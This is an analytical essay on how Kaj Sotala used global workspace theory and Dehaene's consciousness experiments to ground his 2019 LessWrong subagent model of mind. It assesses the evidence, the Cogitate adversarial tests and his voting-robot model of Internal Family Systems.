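# Kaj Sotala's use of global workspace theory to ground subagent models of mind

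## Global workspace theory and the problem Sotala wanted it to solve

Global workspace theory is a theory of how some of the brain's activity becomes conscious. On this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, nearly all of them outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared medium, the global workspace, from which all those processes can receive it. The psychologist Bernard Baars developed the theory in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later worked out how a brain might implement it.

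In 2019 the Finnish writer Kaj Sotala put the theory to a different use in *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of posts on LessWrong, a discussion site about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. He interpreted the theory's competing brain processes as subagents, which are subsystems of a person that each have aims and can conflict with one another. In his one-line description of the series, he writes that the subsystems communicate "in part" through the workspace, which leaves room for other channels.

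### Baars's theatre

Baars started with the question of how a brain that does so much in parallel, mostly without awareness, can produce a narrow stream of consciousness that takes one thing at a time. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (Baars, Geld and Kozma, 2021) restates this question. He did not set out to explain inner conflict.

Simple tests show how narrow conscious capacity is. People can keep about seven unrelated items in mind, and only about four if they cannot rehearse them. Baars (1997) remarks in *In the Theatre of Consciousness* that a cheap calculator can store more numbers than a person can hold in immediate memory. Someone who hears two stories at once, one in each ear, can follow only one. Yet the cortex contains about 55 billion neurons, by the estimate Baars used, and they are all active together.

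Baars's answer is that whatever gets through the bottleneck can reach almost any specialised process in the brain. In one of his examples, a biofeedback experiment, people listened over headphones to the electrical activity of one of their own motor neurons and learned within half an hour to make it fire in drumrolls. They were conscious only of the sound and didn't know how they controlled the neuron, because unconscious processes did that. Another example is the word "set", which means one thing after "tennis" and another after "tools". A reader who is conscious of both words gets the right meaning at once. Baars wrote in 1997 that nobody had shown people combining two separate words in this way when the words were presented unconsciously.

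These examples follow contrastive analysis, his name for the method he used to build the theory. He compares a conscious process with an unconscious one that is as similar as possible and asks what differs. A word that someone has just said silently and let fade from awareness can still be retrieved for about ten seconds, so its presence in memory cannot be what made it conscious.

Baars compares the mind to a theatre. The stage is working memory, which keeps a small amount of information active for seconds at a time. Attention is a spotlight, and only what it lights is fully conscious. The actors are potential thoughts, images and sensations competing for the spotlight. The audience, sitting in the dark, is made up of unconscious specialist processes, such as the mental dictionary, the rules of grammar, autobiographical memory and routines for movement. Whatever is in the spotlight is broadcast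 to the whole audience, and each process uses what it can. Other unconscious processes, such as the visual system's assumption that light falls from above, work backstage to shape what appears on stage.

Information also travels from unconscious processes to consciousness. When someone is asked for their mother's maiden name, they pause briefly and then answer. In the theatre metaphor, an actor on stage calls out a question, specialists in the audience work on it unconsciously, and one of them brings the answer onto the stage.

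Baars's theatre has no single inner spectator, although the metaphor seems to call for one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne had attacked the idea of a "Cartesian Theatre" in which experience comes together at one point in the brain, and Baars agrees that no such point exists. His audience is a crowd of specialists, none of which is the self. The director stands for the executive functions that steer behaviour by long-term goals, but it too works outside consciousness and has to use the stage like the rest. So the theory already described a mind that coordinates itself with no single part in charge, which is most of what a theory of subagents needs.

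The theory also came from a field where talk of many cooperating agents was normal. Baars took the architecture from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, whose groups built programs out of separate specialists that solved problems through a common memory. Baars (1997), *Neural hypotheses derived from Global Workspace Theory*, describes the main job of consciousness as making such a "blackboard" possible in the brain, so that specialists that otherwise work alone can post results and read one another's. Sotala's reading also had a precedent in *Mind the gap* (2014), a paper on creativity published five years before his series, which explicitly described Baars's theory as a multi-agent architecture and compared its specialists to the experts in Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*.

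There is still a gap between a specialist and a subagent. In Baars's theatre metaphor, contents such as thoughts and images compete for the spotlight, and he does not say that the specialists behind them want anything. He comes closest in a later example, written with colleagues, of an unconscious snake detector that monitors the conscious scene of a sunlit bush and distinguishes the real snake from the shadow of a branch. They allow that unconscious processes of this general kind, which they liken to critics, can interrupt the flow of consciousness when they detect a serious problem. A process that monitors the workspace for one sort of danger and interrupts when it finds it looks a little like an agent with an interest, much more so than a process that works out whether a word is a noun.

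### The neuronal version

Dehaene, the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues call their account the global neuronal workspace. They keep Baars's division of labour and propose neural wiring for it. Dehaene and Changeux (2005) write in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* that most of the cortex consists of automatic processors, each tuned to one type of information and connected mainly to its neighbours. They also posit a distinct set of workspace neurons, whose long fibres carry signals to and from many distant areas. Processors with no direct connection to one another can exchange information through these neurons.

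The wiring also produces what Dehaene and Changeux call ignition, a sudden, self-sustaining spread of activity that the theatre image doesn't capture. They simulated a small network with four levels, from early sensory areas up to high-level ones, and fed it stimuli of varying length. A very short stimulus sent a short pulse of activity up through the levels, and the pulse died out. When a stimulus lasted past a critical duration, the higher levels became active enough to send signals back down to the lower levels that had excited them. The lower levels responded, and the loop kept itself going for 200 to 300 milliseconds.

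Ignition could also explain why consciousness is so narrow. The simulated network could settle into only one coherent state at a time, and while in that state it blocked signals from outside. Dehaene and Changeux propose this as the mechanism of inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to notice something conspicuous in front of them. A simulation can only show that this kind of wiring can produce ignition. The evidence that real brains do the same comes from laboratory experiments, which take up much of a popular book by Dehaene that Sotala reviewed in January 2019.

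For vision, *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (2009) sets out three conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient under the model:

- Neurons in the visual areas must explicitly represent the content.
- That representation must be strong enough and last long enough to reach a second stage, which involves parietal and prefrontal areas in particular.
- Signals travelling up and attention working downwards must together ignite a brain-wide state that sustains itself.

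The core of the account has changed little. In lecture slides from February, Dehaene (2026) still describes conscious access as the ignition of a subset of workspace neurons. In his account, the pattern of activity in these neurons defines what the person is conscious of, and the neurons send signals back to all the processors.

Baars and Dehaene differ somewhat over anatomy. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) argued that the evidence points to a major role for the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. Baars and colleagues think the prefrontal cortex takes part in conscious vision, but they insist that global workspace theory does not require any one region to be essential. This disagreement matters little for Sotala's project, which depends more on the arrangement of parallel specialists and a shared channel than on where in the brain it is located.

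To specify what he means by "conscious", Sotala follows Dehaene (2014), who in *Consciousness and the Brain* separates three things that people conflate in everyday speech. Vigilance is the state of being awake. Attention is the focusing of mental resources on a particular piece of information. Conscious access is the entry of some of that attended information into awareness, so that the person can report it to others. Someone can have vigilance and attention without conscious access, for example when they are wide awake and staring at the right spot on a screen but don't see an image because it is too faint or too brief.

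Ordinary grammar marks part of the difference. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) point out that "The patient was still conscious" is about vigilance, whereas "I was not conscious of the red light" is about access. Dehaene and colleagues (2006) add the preconscious, which is information that could enter awareness now but has not. This category matters for any theory of hidden motives. Dehaene and Sotala nearly always mean access when they say "consciousness" without qualification.

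### Access, report and felt experience

So the theory explains why people can report some of what their brains process and use it freely in reasoning, but not the rest. People disagree about whether it also explains felt experience, such as what pain feels like.

Dehaene thinks that global access explains conscious experience, or at least that nothing will be left to explain. He and Naccache proposed in 2001 that the global availability of information is what we experience as a conscious state, and his 2026 slides repeat the claim. In his 2014 book, he calls the idea of phenomenal consciousness separate from access "highly misleading" and a step towards dualism, and he predicts that the puzzle will disappear once scientists understand access. Baars is more cautious, writing that global access may be a necessary condition for consciousness and that nobody yet knows which conditions are sufficient.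 He lists five further candidates, including access by some kind of self-system.

Others deny that global access is even necessary for consciousness. "Local" theorists, as the BSPS review of the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's book *In Consciousness We Trust* calls them, include Victor Lamme and Ned Block. They hold that certain activity in the sensory areas is enough for conscious perception, whether or not the information reaches the rest of the brain. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers global workspace theory probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, but in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) he treats access as one of ten features that might turn out to be essential to experience.

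Schwitzgebel gives two reasons for doubt in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*. First, there may be experience outside the workspace. Many people believe they feel their feet in their shoes all day, though the feeling is rarely broadcast. They may be wrong, like someone who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they look. But failing to remember a sensation from two minutes ago does not prove it was absent. Second, there may be broadcast without experience. A speaker's wish to impress colleagues can shape a whole talk, affecting word choice, posture and mood, without occupying the speaker's mind from moment to moment.

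The possibility of experience outside the workspace is not much of a problem for Sotala. Inner conflict is about which processes get which information and what the person then does, and a model of that doesn't have to explain what pain feels like. The ambitious speaker is a bigger problem for him. If a goal can influence so much of the mind without entering awareness, then subsystems can also interact outside consciousness, and much of their bargaining could be unconscious. The words "in part" in his description of the series allow for that, but the workspace would then explain somewhat less.

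Dehaene treats entry into the workspace as all-or-nothing, so any content that enters becomes available to every process. In Dennett's rival picture, "fame in the brain", fame comes in degrees, and a content can be available to some processes but not others. A subagent theory built on Dennett's picture therefore can't assume, as one built on Dehaene's can, that all subagents have access to the same information.

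### The leaky abstraction

The problem Sotala wanted to solve was a habit of thought he saw in himself and his readers, not access or experience. People tend to think of themselves and others as agents who act on their beliefs to achieve their goals. In *Sequence introduction*, the first post in the series, he grants that this model is often useful but calls it a "leaky abstraction".

The term "leaky abstraction" comes from computer science. An abstraction hides the details of a thing so that its users need not think about them. For example, a folder on a distant server can look just like a folder on the user's own machine, and for most purposes the user can forget the difference. The abstraction leaks when the connection drops, because the folder freezes and the user has to know about networks to understand why. Sotala claims that modeling a person as having one set of goals and one set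 of beliefs is an abstraction that leaks in the same way. Someone may want to finish a thesis, believe that working today is the best way to do it, and still spend the day on something else. The model doesn't predict this and does little to explain it.

Scott Alexander, another LessWrong writer, had already made a version of this point in his essays on a "blue-minimizing robot", and Sotala did not present it as new. He added a criticism of the site's founding essays, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Sequences", which traced many failures of reasoning to cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement. Sotala argues that biases are the natural place to look if one has already assumed that a person is a single goal-directed agent, because then only a fault in the agent's processing can explain why it misses its goals. He calls this the biggest flaw of the Sequences because, he says, learning about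 biases does not seem to make people much more effective. He cites no studies for that claim in the introduction. It reads as the judgement of someone who had spent years in the community, and a reader who found the bias literature useful has no particular reason to accept it.

Sotala goes on to say that knowing the abstraction leaks is not enough, and that one also needs a better account of the details underneath. He planned to draw on neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation. He started with global workspace theory because he saw it as the component of a multiagent model that deals with how the agents exchange information. He describes his review of Dehaene's book as a "neuroscientific grounding before we get more speculative", and the posts that follow are indeed more speculative. One of them leads to Internal Family Systems, a psychotherapy that treats the mind as a set of interacting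 parts. Sotala admits that the therapy had put him off for a long time because it sounded fake and his own mind did not seem split like that. He wanted a mechanism that would make this way of talking about the mind credible. Another post takes up akrasia, the philosophical term for acting against one's better judgement, and explains it as disagreement among subagents about what to do.

The Foundational Research Institute, since renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk, supported the work. It lists the series among its research as Sotala (2019), *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, dated 7 January 2019.

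Calling a part of the mind an "agent" commits Sotala to very little. He borrowed a technical definition under which an agent is anything that has values, a model of the world, and a search process for finding actions that serve the values given the model. Even a thermostat qualifies, since its value is the temperature on the dial, its model of the world is a single reading of the room, and its search is a choice between heating and no heating. A subagent is then a part of the mind that can be described in the same terms, even if each element is crude. The snake detector easily qualifies, and so do many of Baars's other specialists if the definition is applied generously.

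Because the bar for being a subagent is low, a specialist easily counts as one. For the same reason, the label conveys hardly anything until someone specifies the subagent's goals and how it achieves them, and critics soon asked whether the term added anything at all.

Sotala says his subagents are not multiple personalities. A subagent need not have a name, a voice or a view of itself, any more than a thermostat does. But in a summary he later added to the introduction, he places everyday procrastination and dissociative identity disorder (formerly called multiple personality disorder) on a single continuum of how severely a person's memory networks are fragmented.

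## January 2019: what Sotala took from Dehaene's book

Sotala took the evidence for his series mainly from Dehaene's *Consciousness and the Brain*, which he reviewed in January 2019 in *Book Summary*. Most of the review summarises Dehaene's experiments and how Dehaene interpreted them. Sotala also adds a theory about competing plans of action from outside the book, and at the end he restates the main findings with the word "subagents" in place of "systems".

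### What people do and don't see

Many of the experiments use masking. A computer flashes a word such as "radio" between meaningless shapes, which hide the word if the flash is short enough. At about 40 milliseconds nobody sees it. At about 50 milliseconds (the figure varies from person to person) people see it roughly half the time. They report seeing either the whole word or nothing, rather than gradually more of it as the flash gets longer.

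Brain recordings show a similar jump. Dehaene flashed words for 43 milliseconds and found that activity from an unseen word weakened as it moved forward from the visual cortex. Activity from a seen word grew as it travelled, until it reached large parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex and distant areas rose and fell together. This is ignition, Sotala's main evidence that a conscious content reaches many systems at once. Magnetic stimulation suggests that this spread helps produce conscious perception. One pulse to the brain can make people see a movement that isn't there, and a second pulse, timed to stop the signal from reaching the workspace, makes them report no movement.

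The all-or-nothing picture is a simplification. In the lecture *L’ignition, une signature cérébrale de l’accès à la conscience*, Dehaene (2026) describes an experiment he and two colleagues published in 2016, in which people compared the angle of a briefly flashed grid with that of a later one. They still got 58% right when they had not seen the flashed grid. An unseen grid could also go through nearly all the same processing steps as a seen one, only more weakly and briefly. Seen and unseen trials still diverge sharply after about 300 milliseconds, so there is a kind of threshold, but Dehaene calls the all-or-none division "true only in first approximation". As with Schwitzgebel's ambitious speaker, information can travel far through the brain without becoming conscious.

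Unseen words and numbers also influence what people do next, which is called priming. An unseen "range" speeds up the response to a visible "RANGE", while an unseen "anger", which has the same letters, does not. *Book Summary* attributes this to the word's meaning, but recognising the same spelling in capitals would be enough to explain it. The experiments with numbers are better evidence that people process the meaning of things they don't consciously see. People judge whether a visible digit is larger or smaller than 5, and they are faster if an unseen digit just before it was on the same side of 5. An unseen 3 also helps with a visible 4 more than an unseen 2 does, so some process must have registered roughly how big the unseen number was. In epilepsy patients with electrodes near the amygdala, a region involved in fear, unseen words like "danger" raised activity there and unseen words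 like "fridge" did not.

Much specialised work goes on unconsciously. Sotala relies on the attentional blink to show that consciousness is narrow. People watch a rapid stream of digits and have to remember the few letters in it. They remember the first letter easily, but if a second follows very soon after, they often don't notice it. According to Dehaene, the workspace is still busy with the first letter, and by the time it is free, the signal from the second has faded.

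Sotala concludes from this that consciousness can contain only a single mental object at a time. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. One reader asked how it fits with people's ability to hold several items in working memory. Sotala replied that an "object" can be a chunk of information, and that separate short-term stores may keep feeding items back into the workspace one after another. This is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test, because almost anything a person is aware of at one moment can count as one chunk.

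### Four functions of consciousness

Although much happens without consciousness, Dehaene argues that consciousness has several functions. In Sotala's summary, it settles on one interpretation of the evidence, keeps information available over time, chains mental steps together and lets people share their thoughts.

People have to settle on one interpretation because unconscious processes weigh many hypotheses at once, and a person can't act on all of them. Dehaene compares this to the FBI briefing the US president, who gets a summary of the reports that thousands of agents collect. Some of the evidence comes from ambiguous pictures, which people see first one way and then the other. If the statistics of the picture make one reading 30% likely and the other 70%, people see the first about 30% of the time and the second about 70%. Sotala found this part of the book more speculative than the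 rest.

The evidence on memory is more direct. Robert Clark and Larry Squire repeatedly sounded a tone and then blew a puff of air at people's eyes, to train them to blink at the tone alone. When the tone lasted until the puff arrived, people learned to blink without being aware that the tone predicted the puff. When a short silence separated the two, only those who had noticed the connection learned. Linking two events across even a brief gap therefore seems to require consciousness.

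Dehaene's evidence on chaining operations comes from experiments with masked digits. People don't see the digit, but when the experimenter makes them guess, they can name it, add 2 to it, or tell whether it is smaller than 5. Sotala writes that they typically get each of these right half the time. That is well above chance for naming a digit but exactly chance for a yes-or-no question, so the figure can't be right for all three tasks if people succeed at all of them. When people have to add 2 and then compare the result with 5, they do no better than chance. Dehaene infers that an unconscious process can carry out one operation but can't pass the result on to another. He attributes that step to consciousness, which he compares to a program made of if-then rules.

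In an experiment that might seem to contradict this, people who saw none of five masked arrows could still guess better than chance which way most of them pointed. Dehaene counts this as one operation, a running tally. With unseen arrows, people can't stop after three that point the same way, because that would mean reading the tally and applying a rule to it.

Dehaene suggests that when people share their thoughts, others act like extra modules. A friend's comments change someone's idea much as another part of that person's own brain might. On this view, conversation works much like inner deliberation, which fits a theory that treats the mind as a group of subagents.

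### The tea cup and the competing aims

None of these four functions concerns conflicting desires, a subject Sotala came to through a puzzle in Dehaene's account of decisions. If consciousness is needed to settle on an interpretation to act on, it is odd that cues people never see can guide their choices.

The best example is an experiment by Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues, *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008). Twenty people played a game for money in which a symbol appeared between two masks for 33 or 50 milliseconds. They could make a safe response, which paid nothing, or a risky one, which won a pound, lost a pound or had no effect, depending on the symbol. In a separate test, they could tell whether two masked symbols were the same or different only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet they learned to choose correctly 63% of the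 time in the game, reaching that level about halfway through each session of 120 trials and then improving no further.

Sotala's first answer to the puzzle is that unconscious influence exists but is weak. If the symbols had been visible, people would have learned the right responses in a trial or two. Instead, they needed about 60 trials to get 63% right.

His second answer is the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella's PRISM theory ("parallel responses into skeletal muscle"), which is not from Dehaene's book. It holds that one function of consciousness is to resolve conflicts between brain systems that want to move the same muscles in different ways. Sotala's example is someone carrying a very hot cup of tea, where one system pushes them to drop it and another to get it to the table. He points out that the masking experiments never create such a conflict, because they involve simple goals that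 a single motivational system can handle. He then extends Dehaene's metaphor. The FBI can handle its own business alone, but if it disagrees with the CIA about something that concerns both, they have to bring the dispute into the open. Since the brain has no president, the heads of all the agencies have to work it out among themselves.

Much of the series' picture of inner conflict starts with PRISM, which has less support than the material around it. Sotala says he has "always liked" PRISM, but he cites no experiment for it. Dehaene's experiments show that information spreads widely when it becomes conscious, but not that it spreads so that systems with opposing aims can reach an agreement. Someone could accept every result in the book and still think that the brain settles most conflicts between motives unconsciously and that people only become aware of the outcome.

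### From systems to subagents

At the end of *Book Summary*, Sotala lists the points he wants to carry forward. Consciousness can contain only one mental object at a time. The brain has many systems, which do much of their work unconsciously. When an object becomes conscious, many of these systems synchronise their processing around it. The brain also resembles a set of specialised rules, each of which responds to particular kinds of mental objects. He then proposes to treat the systems as "literally technically subagents" and restates the list in those terms. The subagents can direct their joint attention to only one object at a time, many of them synchronise around an object when it becomes conscious, and each carries out its task when it sees the kind of object it cares about.

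Most of the new list only changes a noun. Sotala's loose definition of an agent allows this without new evidence, and the change adds no predictions. The only substantive change is in the last point, where a rule that responds to an object becomes a subagent that "cares about" it. A process that registers the size of a number responds to numbers, but it would be strange to say that it cares about them or would resist if the person decided to think about something else.

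Some of the systems in the book come closer than the rest to having an interest, and these are the best candidates for subagents in the ordinary sense. One process learned which unseen symbols won money and assigned them a value, and people later preferred those symbols when they saw them unmasked. A region near the amygdala reacted to danger but not to neutral things such as refrigerators. Calling a system a subagent is useful mainly because it prompts readers to ask what the system is trying to bring about, which the word "system" does not. Dehaene's experiments leave that question open for nearly all of the systems.

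### Was the evidence reliable?

Sotala knew that some results in a 2014 psychology book might not replicate. He argued that the book's conclusions were "at least reasonably reliable in their broad strokes", even if some details were wrong. A friend had told him that people in consciousness research generally trusted workspace theories. One project had replicated all nine of the key cognitive psychology findings it tested, and a larger one in 2015 had replicated 50% of the recent cognitive psychology results it tested, compared with 25% in social psychology. He added that faulty statistics in brain imaging would not affect the behavioural results.

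The point about behaviour is good. The replication rates are less reassuring, because they describe a field rather than this book, and a rate of 50% is a poor reason to rely on any one experiment. Sotala acknowledged this when he limited his confidence to the general picture.

Sotala used learning from masked cues in his own argument. *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) found the effect again, with arrows as the hidden cues. But participants learned nothing when an oval flashed on the opposite side of the screen just before the arrow and drew their attention away. This matters for Sotala's summary, which wrongly says that the players in the original game did not know about the hidden shapes. Pessiglione and colleagues had told them that the outcome depended on a symbol behind the mask and encouraged them to follow their intuition,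 so they had good reason to attend to it.

Later results weakened the case for the effect. In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022) set the display time for each person separately and asked after every trial what the symbol had looked like and whether the answer was a guess. They then set aside the trials on which people had answered correctly and with some confidence. People's hearts normally slow more after a loss than after a win. This difference appeared when people had seen the symbol but not when they hadn't, which suggests that the brain had not learned what the unseen symbols were worth. Skora and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people did not learn once the experimenters controlled strictly for awareness. The original experiment had hinted at the problem too, since Pessiglione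 and colleagues had to exclude two people who could see parts of the symbols and had won unusually large sums.

If the sceptics are right, Sotala loses an example but not much of his argument. He wanted to show that unconscious learning is weak compared with conscious learning, and the workspace would be even more important if there were no unconscious learning in these experiments. Subagents could still learn unconsciously in daily life, where people can usually see the cue and are only unaware of what they are learning from it. Dehaene gives another example that fits this description, in which people drawing visible cards from four decks start to sweat before picking from a bad deck, even when they can't yet say which decks are bad.

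### The Cogitate test

The most demanding test of Dehaene's theory came six years after the review, when the Cogitate Consortium published *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in *Nature* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025). The study compared Dehaene's theory with integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself and locates it mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories, including Dehaene, agreed on the predictions in advance, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each clearly visible for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in 34 epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

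Workspace theorists had predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry the content of what people saw, and the researchers found some of that content there. They could tell a face from an object about 70% of the time using the prefrontal electrodes, compared with more than 95% using electrodes at the back of the brain. The prefrontal electrodes were enough to do this even when faces and objects were irrelevant to the participants' task. The researchers found no sign in the prefrontal cortex of which particular face or object it was, and almost no information about which way a face was turned, although participants could plainly see it.

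The theorists had also predicted two bursts of ignition, one when a picture appeared and another when it vanished and the workspace had to update. The first burst occurred, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair. Ten electrodes in visual areas did. Evidence for communication between regions was mixed. The measure everyone had agreed on beforehand showed no support for the theory, but one the researchers added later showed brief links between the prefrontal cortex and the areas that respond to faces and objects, at about the predicted time. The rival theory did no better overall, since the sustained synchrony it predicted at the back of the cortex did not appear.

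Workspace theorists disputed the conclusions. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, a preprint defending the theory, emphasises that pictures triggered prefrontal activity regardless of their duration or relevance to the task. It adds that every picture was clearly visible, so the study could not test the theory's central claim about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. Dehaene suggested that participants briefly became aware of each picture and then thought about something else, so they never consciously noticed it vanish. He proposed making the disappearance matter, for instance by having an object slip behind a screen.

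That explanation is reasonable, but Dehaene offered it after the results were in, and his side had approved the prediction. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a commentary from October 2026, points out that weak instruments are not a good explanation for the missing second burst, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the pictures appeared. Dehaene may still be right about the missing burst, since the study did not track how long people stayed aware of each picture.

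A second Cogitate experiment does compare seen with unseen pictures. In *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues (2026) had people play a video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background. On a third of the trials, the game paused and people said whether they had just seen something. The researchers trained a program on the brain recordings from those trials and used it to sort the remaining trials into seen and unseen. Seen pictures produced one signal at about 220 to 270 milliseconds and another from about 320 to 550, even when nobody had to report. A later wave, the P3b, appeared only when people had to report. Workspace researchers had long treated such a late wave as a mark of ignition, so some of what they measured was probably the act of reporting. The second signal fits a theory in which awareness needs a second stage,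 but it doesn't show that this stage is a broadcast. Tests in animals are also under way, and Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published their plan for monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

### What the subagent model needs

Most of the Cogitate results don't affect Sotala's model, because it doesn't depend on where in the brain the workspace is. Ferrante and colleagues say they tested where and how the brain might implement a workspace, and a theorist could change those details while keeping the workspace. A recent study that Dehaene discusses in his lecture found that activity in the thalamus, deep in the brain, begins to differ between seen and unseen trials at around 200 milliseconds, and that the thalamus then synchronises with the prefrontal cortex. Sotala would have to change very little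 in his model if the thalamus turned out to matter most.

Sotala does need a medium that many processes share, that holds little at a time and that makes its content widely available. The limit on capacity is the most secure of these features. It is supported by behavioural findings such as the attentional blink, and the Cogitate experiment, which showed people one clear picture at a time, did not challenge it. Wide availability is less secure. If the prefrontal cortex receives information that a face is present but not which way it is turned, perhaps only a summary of each experience is broadcast. Sotala's model could accommodate that, since a subagent that fears dogs needs the information that a dog is present but may not need its exact angle. It would be more serious if the workspace regularly failed to update when the contents of experience changed, because subagents would then be reacting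 to something the person was no longer conscious of.

Sotala's account also requires the subagents to have different aims and to use the workspace to resolve their conflicts. Neither the Cogitate results nor the experiments in Dehaene's book provide evidence for or against this.

Steve Byrnes, another LessWrong writer, first learned of the global neuronal workspace from *Book Summary* and thought it summarized the book fairly, but *Rethinking Consciousness* persuaded him of a different view of consciousness. In it, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and that people believe they have an inner awareness because this model describes attention that way. Byrnes still centred his explanation of Graziano's theory on the workspace. He disagreed with Dehaene about why people say they are conscious, and he could accept Sotala's account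 of how parts of the mind share information without accepting Dehaene's account of experience.

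## The voting model of early 2019 and the objection that subagents are redundant

Sotala took the workspace from Dehaene's experiments, but they included no conflicting aims, so he added these by designing an imaginary robot. *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, posted on 26 January 2019, starts with a robot that has to learn about the real world without destroying itself, then adds one component at a time until the design resembles the mind as Internal Family Systems (IFS) describes it. Sotala offers this as a reason to think that something like IFS could be true, not as proof, and warns that there was "conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence" for the therapy.

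### A robot that avoids catastrophes

The robot begins with reinforcement learning, trying things out and repeating whatever brings reward. In the real world this is risky, because some mistakes would wreck the robot, and it might forget a narrow escape and do the same thing again. Sotala borrows a remedy from Lipton and colleagues, who proposed in 2016 keeping a separate, permanent store of "danger states", the situations that came just before a catastrophe. If burning a finger on a hot stove is the catastrophe, being about to touch the stove is a danger state. The robot uses this store to train a fear model, which estimates how likely a new situation is to end badly.

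Lipton and colleagues assumed that designers could label the catastrophes in advance. Sotala's robot instead has sensors for damage and low battery. When the sensors register enough distress, the robot drops everything else to get away, and it saves a memory of the situation and what led up to it. Later it replays the memory in its workspace to train the fear model. From then on, the fear model sends distress into the workspace whenever it detects similar features in what the robot sees or imagines while planning. If the robot imagines touching a stove, for example, the distress will tend to make it imagine something else.

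By the time the robot is afraid, however, it is already close to the danger. Sotala therefore pairs each fear model with a manager, which learns what situations would set off the fear and blocks actions that lead there. In his example, the robot has to avoid violent protesters who blame robots for unemployment. The fear model recognises the signs they wear, and the manager keeps the robot away from their headquarters. He adapted the manager from Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, who in 2017 described a program that learns to predict which actions a human overseer would forbid and blocks them. If the robot becomes afraid anyway, a firefighter does whatever will end the fear quickly.

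Two more subagents complete the design. The default planning subagent proposes whatever it expects to bring the most reward, but it has little influence. The self-narrative subagent records the robot's actions as the work of a single "I".

IFS names three kinds of parts. Exiles hold memories of painful events that the person could not cope with at the time. Managers arrange the person's life to keep the exiles from being stirred up, and firefighters suppress the pain or distract from it when the exiles are stirred up anyway. Managers and firefighters are both called protectors. For example, someone with painful memories of romantic rejection may have a manager that stops them from asking anyone out and a firefighter that makes them drink after a rejection. The robot's store of bad memories corresponds to the exiles. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (25 March 2019), Sotala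 adds that exiles also do the job of the fear model. The planner and the narrator match none of the three kinds.

Sotala disagrees with the IFS claim that exiles split off to protect the rest of the mind from damage. The claim makes no evolutionary sense to him, since a frightening event is only information to the brain. He suggests that the brain isolates the memory of such an event so that the person can't forget it.

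### The voting rule

The subagents submit mental objects to the workspace, such as a feeling of fear or an intention to make breakfast. Subagents that submit the same object are voting for it. At each step, one object enters the workspace by lottery, with a chance equal to its share of the votes. If an intention to act stays there for several steps in a row, the robot carries it out. A subagent's number of votes varies with the situation. For example, a fear model has more votes when something has strongly activated it.

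Sotala gives no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate the rule. Suppose the intention to write a job application has 6 of 10 votes and must win three draws in a row. Its chance of winning the next three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. If a manager adds 5 votes to a distraction, such as reading the news, the intention has 6 of 15 votes, and its chance falls to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064. The manager has cut the chance by more than two thirds without taking any votes from the application.

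Blocking is easier than acting under this rule, because a distraction has to win only one of the three draws. But if the votes stay the same and the draws continue, the application will eventually get its three wins in a row, after about 9 draws on average without the manager and about 24 with it. So a manager mostly causes delay, which fits Sotala's suspicion that many forms of procrastination come from overactive managers.

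The rule also explains why the subagents can't see one another. The workspace broadcasts only the winning object, not the votes or who cast them. The narrator sees an intention to read the news and then sees the robot reading it, so it naturally tells a story about a single agent who felt like reading.

For the same reason, a manager can go unnoticed for years. It can block an action by voting for anything else, without ever submitting anything about the action itself. The narrator may conclude that the robot is forgetful or has mysteriously lost interest. The planner can't see the manager either, so it may try one technique after another for getting itself to work without addressing the cause.

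Alliances also follow from the rule, though not quite in the way Sotala describes. In his example, the robot is near a stove. A curious subagent votes to poke the stove, the planner votes to cook dinner, and a manager that exists only to prevent burns learns to vote for dinner. Sotala says this makes the intention to poke the stove less likely to become conscious, but under his lottery, poking has the same share of the votes whichever rival the manager supports. Voting for dinner helps because an intention must last several steps before the robot acts on it. Suppose curiosity has 4 votes, the planner 2 and the manager 4, and an action again needs three wins in a row. If the manager votes for a daydream that leads to no action, the robot will poke the stove before it starts dinner about 86% of the time. If the manager votes for dinner, this falls to about 27%, because dinner often gets its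 three wins first. The manager can learn to do this by trial and error, without knowing that the planner exists.

Sotala points out that the design has a serious flaw, because managers and firefighters learn to reduce fear rather than danger. A manager may stop the robot from thinking about the protesters, and then it can't plan how to deal with them. A firefighter may keep it looking at pictures of beautiful robots because they drive out its fear of the stove, until it also becomes afraid of never getting breakfast made and returns to the kitchen. Sotala clearly means readers to recognise themselves here. The resemblance is good, but he chose the components with IFS in mind, so it shows only that simple learning systems could produce such a mind.

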